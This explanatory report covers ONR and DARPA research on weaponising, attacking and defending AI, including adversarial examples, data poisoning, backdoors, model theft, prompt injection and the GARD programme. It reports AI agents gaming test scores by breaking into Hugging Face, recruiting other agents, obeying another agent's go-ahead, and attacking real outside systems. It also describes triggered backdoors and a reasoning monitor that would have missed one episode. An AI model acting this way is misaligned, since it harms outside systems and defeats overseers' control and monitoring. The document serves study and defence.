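# The Office of Naval Research and DARPA in weaponising and protecting advanced AI

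## What are ONR and DARPA, and what does it mean to attack or protect an AI system?

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) are research agencies of the US Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. ONR works for the Navy and the Marine Corps, and DARPA works for the armed forces as a whole. They pay universities, companies and laboratories to do much of their research. Their AI research covers the use of AI as a weapon, ways to make an opponent's AI fail, and ways to keep American AI working under attack.

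Much of this work is classified, but the public can read announcements, budget documents, research papers and officials' remarks. These usually show a programme's aims more clearly than what the armed forces did with the result.

### The two agencies

Congress set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946 to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" to support naval power and national security. Ideas that do well now move from basic research through applied research into programmes that build prototypes for the fleet. The military rates a technology's maturity by technology readiness level, from 1, where researchers have observed only a basic principle, to 9, where a system has been proven in use. ONR's *Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) puts the agency's work between level 1 and level 6 or 7, which means a demonstration in realistic or operational conditions. "Adversarial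 AI and Autonomy" is one of the strategy's 63 research areas.

The US created DARPA in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said the US government had half expected a satellite but was shocked by how much weight the rocket had lifted, because such a rocket could perhaps carry a nuclear weapon. A memo of a page and a half created the agency to prevent another such strategic surprise. DARPA now also aims to create surprises for others, so it has reason to study how both American AI and an opponent's AI could fail.

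DARPA hires its programme managers for a few years at a time, and most ideas for programmes come from them. The turnover brings in new ideas, but it also means that a programme ends and somebody else has to pick up whatever it produced. Turek estimated in 2024 that about 70 percent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way.

### From announcement to contract to user

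Both agencies spend much of their research money through broad agency announcements, which describe a problem and invite proposals rather than specifying a product to buy. At DARPA, a programme manager must persuade the agency's leadership to fund the idea before the announcement goes out. Research teams often send a short summary first, and the agency tells them whether a full proposal is worth the effort. Reviewers judge each full proposal on its scientific merit, its relevance to the agency's mission and its cost. They need not rank the proposals, because teams may propose quite different solutions. A contracting officer then negotiates terms with the selected teams for a contract, a grant, or a more flexible agreement that is exempt from many of the ordinary purchasing rules. DARPA commonly divides the work into phases with a test at the end of each, and it can drop a team that falls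 short.

DARPA passes on its results by several routes. Turek named the Chief Digital and AI Office, which can spread a tool across the whole department, as a natural recipient. That office's predecessor took over DARPA algorithms for detecting manipulated images and video. Other results go to industry, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, may later buy the products that come from them. DARPA also releases some results as free software, including defences from its GARD programme, which worked on protecting AI from deceptive inputs.

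ONR hands its results mainly to the Navy's own purchasing offices, and its 2026 strategy acknowledges that these handoffs often fail. They fail because research and purchasing run on different timetables, the fleet's demand is uncertain, and few partners can take a technology through engineering and manufacture. A published result from either agency is therefore weak evidence that any ship or aircraft uses it.

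### Three different activities

AI used as a weapon can steer a drone, pick out a target or find a flaw in an enemy's software. The target need not contain any AI. Turek listed both offensive and defensive cyber tools among the Information Innovation Office's concerns.

Attacking an opponent's AI, called counter-AI, means making that system fail, misjudge or reveal information. The attacker's tools may be very simple. One of Turek's examples was a printed sticker that makes a recognition system label a tank as a school bus.

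Defending an AI system means finding such weaknesses before an opponent does, then removing them or limiting the damage. DARPA's SABER programme, for instance, equips an AI red team, which plays the attacker, to test American battlefield systems.

An AI system is also software, and an intruder can break into it like any other software. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. It deals with the weaknesses that come from learning from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) limits itself to these weaknesses and leaves break-ins to ordinary cybersecurity. This division is convenient for researchers, but a military attacker can combine both approaches, for example by stealing a model through a network intrusion and then studying it for ways to deceive it.

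### The kinds of attack

The definitions below come from the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference vocabulary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) issued a draft that builds on it, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. The draft adds a separate index of these attacks and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, has changed its name in the same way and appears as CAISSI in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

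In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, often without a person noticing anything odd. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Vassilev and colleagues count radar, infrared and laser-ranging images among the data open to this kind of attack, and much military recognition depends on those sensors. The criminals in the real-world cases they describe used cruder methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

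In *data poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. This can be cheap, because developers collect much of their data from the open internet. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can change what developers later download.

Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings have also worked as triggers. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the model works normally unless the tester happens to use the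 trigger. A buyer who adapts someone else's model also takes on this risk. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived both further training by the user and additional safety training.

*Model theft* means copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or imitating the model by querying it. Research that Vassilev and colleagues review found that querying cannot produce an exact copy, although a thief can build a different model that performs about as well. Researchers have recovered the size of an internal layer and the values of one component from commercial language models. Attackers often use the stolen information to prepare another attack, because knowing a model's internals lets them design much better evasion attacks.

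*Prompt injection* is an attack on language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document, to redirect it. (NIST's vocabulary also includes a direct form, in which the user is the attacker.) The attack works because models are designed to receive instructions and data through the same channel, so nothing reliably marks a sentence in a document as data. A chatbot may give a false answer as a result, while an agent that can send messages or run programs may carry out the attacker's instructions.

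The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its structure, weights and training data. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access falls in between, as when the attacker knows the model's structure but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case, and that black-box attacks are the most practical.

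That ranking suits a commercial service that anyone can query, but it fits military targets less well. An enemy cannot query a missile's guidance system, so an attacker would probably have to capture one, steal the model or build a substitute to practise on. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and the public record does not show how often any military has done any of these things.

### A worked example of evasion

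A linear classifier, the simplest kind, scores an input as w·x: it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. For example, the input might be 1,000 sensor readings between 0 and 1, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. A score above zero means "warship" and a score below zero means "fishing boat". In this example, a real warship scores 1.5.

The attacker may change each reading by only 0.02. On the scale of an ordinary digital image, with 255 steps from dark to light, that is about five steps. Wherever the weight is positive the attacker lowers the reading by 0.02, and wherever it is negative the attacker raises it by 0.02. Each change takes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 off the score, which is next to nothing. But there are 1,000 of them and they all push the same way, so the score falls by

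1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

and ends at −0.5. The classifier now reports a fishing boat, although no single reading has changed noticeably.

Random changes of the same size would barely affect the score. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.06, roughly a thirtieth as much as under deliberate changes. This is why a system can cope well with fog, glare and sensor noise but still fail against an opponent.

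The example assumes white-box access, since the attacker has to know which weights are positive. With a linear classifier, an attacker who can only submit queries can do nearly as well if the system reveals its scores. The attacker submits one input, then changes each of the 1,000 readings slightly in turn and records the new score. After 1,001 queries the attacker knows every weight, which is enough both to steal the model and to evade it. Queries do not reveal a deep network so completely, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool one.

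### Why deep networks show a similar weakness

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives this arithmetic. If there are n inputs with an average weight of size m, and each input can change by at most ε, the score can move by up to ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

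Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep (many-layered) network, though not linear overall, is close enough to linear for small changes in its inputs to add up. Engineers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. To test the argument, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each input, then moved every input by ε in whichever direction increased the error. Developers already use this calculation in training, and a single pass is enough. On images of handwritten digits, one type of network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people could still read the digits.

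Later work found the same weakness with much smaller changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined a standard network that labelled 94.78 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

It is less clear whether near-linearity is the right explanation. In its favour, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved in *First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for most current designs, a network's combined sensitivity to all its inputs grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A network with four times as many inputs therefore starts out about twice as sensitive. But the proof covers networks before training, and training could change this relationship.

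*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption directly. Many deep networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. In the tests, the path between them crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes the strict version of the theory. It weakens the adding-up argument less, because a slope can change many times along a path and still lead downhill.

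Newer explanations focus on what networks learn. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can therefore disturb one feature by slightly disturbing many unrelated ones. An older account holds that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label on clean data but vanish under small changes. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by explaining that networks trained to resist attack drop these fragile patterns, which leaves them with fewer features to represent and therefore less overlap.

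Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. Each of the small photographs they used consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that a standard network labels "cat" with high confidence vary in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of cats vary in about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills almost the whole space, and any picture of a dog or an aeroplane lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as the explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and where adversarial examples come from remains an open question. The attacker's calculation works whichever explanation is right.

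### The same calculation as attack and defence

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their attack as a defence. While training a network, they kept generating adversarial examples against its current version and trained it on these, with the correct labels, alongside the clean images. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The defence worked because the researchers could compute the most harmful change; training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the type of noise.

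A team that can harden its own model in this way therefore already has a method of attack, but it lacks the opponent's model. It can partly compensate by using a substitute, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested examples made for the hardened network on the original one, the error rate was 40.9 percent, less than half the rate from a direct attack. Examples made for the original network produced an error rate of 19.6 percent on the hardened one. Both networks had learned the same task from the same images. An opponent's model, trained on data that American researchers may never have seen, would probably be harder to fool using a substitute.

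## Which threats are the agencies preparing for?

ONR's and DARPA's work on AI addresses six groups of threats. Spies and criminals already carry out some of them, while researchers have demonstrated others only in a laboratory or a small field test.

| Threat | Who could carry it out | Access needed | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of military sensors | Opposing armed forces | Control of the object or signal that the sensor picks up, and some knowledge of the model | Laboratory; field test at short range |
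| Poisoned data and compromised suppliers | States, criminals, dishonest contractors | A way into the training data or a supplier's network | Laboratory for backdoors in language models; real incidents for supplier break-ins |
| Model theft | States, rival companies | A network intrusion to copy weights; many user accounts to imitate a model | Real incidents of imitation |
| Manipulation of AI agents | Anyone who can write what an agent reads | None to the model itself | Real attempts by criminals; tests at an AI company |
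| AI-run attacks on other systems | States, criminals | A capable model and a target on a network | Real incidents |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | No attacker needed | Whatever the operator grants or the agent can obtain | Real incidents during tests |

### Deception of military sensors

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether an enemy could use evasion attacks to hide something valuable from American AI. They imagined US forces searching with cameras, radar and intercepted speech. They assumed that the enemy could not tamper with data inside US networks, because an intruder with that much access could do greater damage in other ways. The enemy therefore had to alter the object itself or the signals it gave off.

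They began by measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. Their classifier labelled 73 percent of small photographs correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model, using the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, cut this to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the model's design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute model, cut it to 18 percent. Knowing only the data cut it to 16 percent, and knowing only the design cut it to 15 percent. Secrecy helped the defender, but not by much. The researchers suspected that a substitute was easy to build because the photographs were so uniform. They also let the attacker change every pixel, which nobody can do to a real vehicle.

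For a more realistic test, the researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detection models. The patches cut detection almost to zero when pasted digitally into the models' training images. On the Jeep, they disrupted detection from about 100 feet, but above that height the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances, which rules out using one on a moving vehicle.

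They added that video has about 30 frames a second, so even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would let the system spot the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames look nearly the same, so a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

Attackers had simpler options against radar and speech systems. A corner reflector is a small object that appears as a bright spot on a radar image and can obscure whatever is beside it. In a simulation, putting reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's score for finding and naming them from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining brought it back to 56. In the speech test, a system identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. Calculated adversarial noise reduced this to 70 percent, ordinary static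 to 56 and a lower sampling rate to 32. The comparison slightly favoured the simpler methods, because the adversarial noise was designed to fool transcription rather than speaker recognition.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, because older tricks are often cheaper and work better. Using several kinds of sensor also reduces the risk, since a printed patch does not fool a radar. But they warned against simply relying on whatever most of the sensors report. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, two of its three kinds of sensor had failed to detect her correctly.

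Their reassurance applies only to concealment. They did not study decoys, which an enemy could use to swamp analysts with false alarms, or attacks delivered through a computer network. Their tests also could not measure one advantage of concealment, which is that the defender may never learn it worked. A defender who does notice an attack can usually retrain the model easily against that particular example.

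### Poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

Researchers used to assume that to poison a language model, an attacker must control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

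Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The attack counted as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

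The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Poisoning 0.1 percent of it would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may be why the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

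Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made the model comply with such requests whenever the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These results do not show a complete attack. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives commercial models' safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made an agent sabotage a particular mission might need more examples. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

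The risk of poisoning depends on where a military system's training data comes from. An attacker cannot use a web page to poison a model trained only on the Navy's sonar recordings, but a military chatbot built on a commercial model inherits whatever that model learned from the web. Developers also buy training examples from contractors, and a hostile state could place someone at one of these firms, although researchers have studied this kind of attack much less.

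Break-ins at suppliers are already common. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, a 2026 campaign against shared open-source software reached employees' devices at OpenAI, which isolated the affected systems and replaced credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An intruder with this kind of access might be able to tamper with a model, but that is not known to have happened in either case.

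### Theft of models

An attacker can copy a model's weights only by breaking into a computer that holds them or capturing a device that runs them. Imitating a model is easier, because a company that sells access to a model has to let it answer customers' questions. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in a campaign that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators made Anthropic's model, Claude, write out its reasoning, then used the text to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

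Anthropic, a competitor of Alibaba, made the attribution itself. If it is right, the campaign shows that a well-funded organisation can copy a model's abilities on a large scale without access to its weights. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to such a copy. An attacker could also use the copy as the substitute model to practise on.

### Chinese and Russian interest in opponents' military AI

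The public evidence on Chinese and Russian counter-AI research is indirect. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, recovering the product's architecture, parts list and dependence on particular suppliers. The group seemed especially interested in AI vision software for drones.

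This kind of knowledge could help an attacker design ways to blind or mislead the drone. It would also help someone copy the product or disrupt its supply chain. Anthropic does not report that the group attacked the vision system itself.

In a separate case, a China-based user who claimed to lead a team of defence intelligence writers had Claude collect public information on American directed-energy weapons, including a microwave weapon for use against drone swarms. The user wanted to reverse-engineer one of the weapons and develop countermeasures. Counter-AI work also involves studying an opponent's weapon to defeat it, although the target in this case was not an AI system.

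China and Russia could both build on published research. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers publish most new attacks on AI openly, unlike most methods of breaking into computers. Academics have already fooled classifiers trained on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's public radar images of military vehicles, though only by altering the images digitally. This evidence does not show how far the Chinese and Russian armed forces have taken such methods.

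### Manipulation of AI agents

An attacker can manipulate an AI agent just by putting text where the agent will read it. Anthropic lists this method, called prompt injection, among criminals' opportunistic methods and says they aim it at software that companies use to run language models and agents. Anthropic does not say how often it succeeds.

Messages from other agents can also steer an agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 during which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI concluded that the agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

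*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found organised persuasion in the same incident. Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little computing budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but would help the group.

The incident shows that messages can sway agents, although no outsider planted these ones. A military whose many agents share a communication channel would have to consider what a single forged message could do. Intelligence work is exposed too, because an agent that summarises captured documents has to read text the enemy wrote.

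### AI-run attacks on other systems

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

The group that stole the drone software also had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer did. People still set the goals and refined the automated workflows. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, defence bodies and drone makers. Defenders who learned to recognise an attacker's tools used to gain time while the attacker built new ones, but automatic rewriting takes much of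 that time away.

Criminals also became faster. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are. AI may also be capable of more than these cases show, since none of the attackers used Anthropic's most capable models.

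Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing. Michael gave Anthropic's model Mythos as an example. The same week, a presidential order set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity that involves the AI companies.

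### Agents that exceed their instructions

In this case, an operator gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent does something the operator did not allow, whereas in the other five cases somebody intends harm.

The Hugging Face break-in is the largest public example. AI agents carried it out while taking a test of hacking ability. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway.

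Wijk and colleagues put much of the blame on impossible tasks. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents given one of these searched widely for a way to cheat. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The company identified four causes: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and tending to adopt other agents' goals.

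OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the later break-in more likely. One internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

The outside investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI's offices and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

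Anthropic's models got into real outside systems in four incidents, also during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September 2026 and now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

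In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic reran the episode from several points, making it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic searched its training for a single root cause but found none.

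The company believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But a configuration error cannot fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

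In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later models did so about 30 percent of the time. One of the company's new monitors, an AI that reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the original episode because it concluded from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

All these models ran with reduced safeguards or none, and all had instructions to hack something, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But military use may be closer to the tests. An agent built for cyber operations would have orders to attack, and its operators might remove the restrictions that apply to the public. It would also have to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones, which Opus 4.7 failed to do.

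### Assumptions behind existing defences

Protecting military AI against each of these threats may not be enough if AI also changes what an opponent can build. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that AI will change this. The paper, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also questions several assumptions behind current defence plans.

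One assumption is that science advances at a fairly predictable pace. The first Columbia-class submarine has been under construction since 2020 and is due for completion in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Its designers had to guess which technologies it would face. AI has already upset such forecasts. From 1994 to 2016, researchers raised the accuracy of predictions for the hardest protein structures from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, they would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years.

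AI may also weaken the assumption that a difficult discovery requires a team of rare experts. Generous and colleagues estimate that six mathematicians might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code. They say AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea is far less likely to work, the search can be worthwhile as long as checking an answer takes little time or money.

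Cheaper discovery would also weaken the assumption that only states can afford the most dangerous weapons. Deterrence depends on an attacker expecting to be identified and punished, but AI might make an attack untraceable or bury the evidence in disinformation. An AI outside human control might not respond to threats at all.

The examples of rapid progress come from fields where AI did unusually well, so they are a poor guide to the average pace. The authors also propose a large new computing centre for the national laboratories, which gives them an interest in the conclusion. In November 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this did not reassure them much, because a country that made one would keep it secret.

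They propose that the US search for these threats itself, on a large scale, because nobody can predict what many thousands of AI agents might discover. They acknowledge that preparing a wider range of American weapons in response could start a destabilising arms race.

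## Can a model be made to resist deliberate deception?

Training can make a model much harder to deceive, and a defender can sometimes prove that small changes to an input will not alter the model's answer. Both protections cover only the changes the defender anticipated. In 2019 DARPA set out to find broader defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme.

### What GARD set out to do

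DARPA thought attackers were winning. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race in which researchers answered each new defence with an attack that got round it, while attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target. Most defences worked only against particular attacks, and nobody had a full theory of why models could be fooled. The intelligence agencies also knew of the problem, and in December 2018 they had paid for a workshop that included a session on getting round defences, recorded in Casola and Ali's *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (2019).

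Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first programme manager, wanted defences that worked more like an immune system, which recognises an attack, defeats it and remembers it. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she said developers had "rushed ahead" while paying little attention to the weaknesses of machine learning.

The programme had three strands. Theory teams would work out what makes a model vulnerable and how well any defence could do. Defence teams would protect models that handle images and either sound or video. An evaluation team would build a testbed, and DARPA barred it from also working on defences so that no team would evaluate its own work. The four-year plan started with single sensors and ended with combinations such as sound and video. Each phase would include at least one test in the physical world.

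DARPA left military systems and data out of GARD. It also told the teams to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones. This made the work easier to share, but a good score would not show that a defence could protect a Navy radar or withstand an attack that an opponent had kept secret.

### How DARPA planned to score a defence

DARPA's two main scores compare four accuracy figures. N is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and P is its accuracy under attack without a defence. B is its accuracy under attack with the standard defence of the time, and M is its accuracy with the new defence.

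The first score, (M − P)/(N − P), is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second, (M − P)/(B − P), is the accuracy the new defence restores divided by the accuracy the standard defence restores. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate normally (N), 10 percent accurate under attack with no defence (P), 34 percent with the standard defence (B) and 70 percent with the new one (M). The new defence restores 60 of the 80 lost points, so the first score is 0.75. The standard defence restores 24, so the second score is 2.5.

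By the final phase, DARPA wanted the first score to exceed 0.95 and the second to exceed 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. Since a defence can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack removed, a score above 100 is possible only if the standard defence restores less than 1 percent of the loss. DARPA presumably expected existing defences to be almost useless for sound and video.

### Adversarial training

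The standard defence was a stronger form of the training that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits. It solves one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no part of δ exceeds ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct label. L measures the model's error, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The training alternates between looking for the worst change and teaching the model to withstand it:

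1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each colour value, calculate which direction of change increases the model's error, and move the value slightly that way.
3. Repeat this several times from the altered image. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
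5. Move to the next batch and make new altered images, because the model has changed and so have its weak points.

*ARMOR++* (2026) gives a recent example involving a model that detects faked images. The researchers retrained it for 30 passes through the data, with altered images making up half of each batch. They made each alteration in ten steps of 1/255, capping the total at 8/255. The retrained detector classified 94.6 percent of unaltered images correctly. A strong standard attack, prepared without access to the detector, succeeded 6.1 percent of the time. ARMOR++, a system in which AI agents combine several kinds of attack, succeeded 19.8 percent of the time under the same conditions.

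The researchers had not tuned ARMOR++ to beat this defence, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. ARMOR++ may have done better than the standard attack because it mixes different kinds of change, while the detector was trained against only one.

DARPA had pointed out this limit in its call for proposals. Adversarial training protects against changes measured in one chosen way, and attacks of another kind still succeed. For example, training on faint changes to every pixel leaves out stickers that completely change a few pixels. The training is also slow because, with the settings above, searching for harmful changes makes each batch take roughly six times as much computation.

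### Why defences fail when attackers adapt

Many defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed soon afterwards. Often the inventors had tried only existing attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and design an attack for it.

The warship classifier described earlier, whose score falls by 2 when an attacker shifts every reading by 0.02, shows how this can mislead. Suppose the defender rounds each reading to the nearest 0.05 before the classifier uses it. A very slight change to a reading usually doesn't change the rounded value, so an attack that relies on measuring the effects of slight changes detects none and fails, which makes the defence look perfect.

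The rounding hides the direction of attack but doesn't make the classifier any safer, because an attacker who knows about it can work out the directions from the original classifier and shift every reading by 0.02 as before. If the readings are spread evenly, about 40 percent of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.05, so the average shift is still 0.02 and the score still falls by about 2.

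In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted by a leading conference relied on hiding gradient information. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using attacks designed for each defence.

Defences that add randomness have a similar weakness, because an attacker can average over many random versions to find a change that works on most of them. In the *ARMOR++* tests, randomly resizing each image cut the standard attack's success to 9.4 percent and ARMOR++'s to 27.6 percent, but neither attack used this averaging.

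The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* concludes that tests without adaptive attackers have very little value. It also warns against relying on weak attacks such as Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step method.

A separate DARPA project at the University of California, Riverside, has worked on both defence and attack. Route Fifty's *Thwarting adversarial AI with context awareness* describes a defence that checks whether the objects in a scene belong together. A speed-limit sign at a pedestrian crossing, for example, may be an altered stop sign. The defence performed over 20 percent better than a leading method that ignored context. But the researchers realised that an attacker could alter the rest of the scene to match, and they began designing such attacks.

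### What GARD left behind

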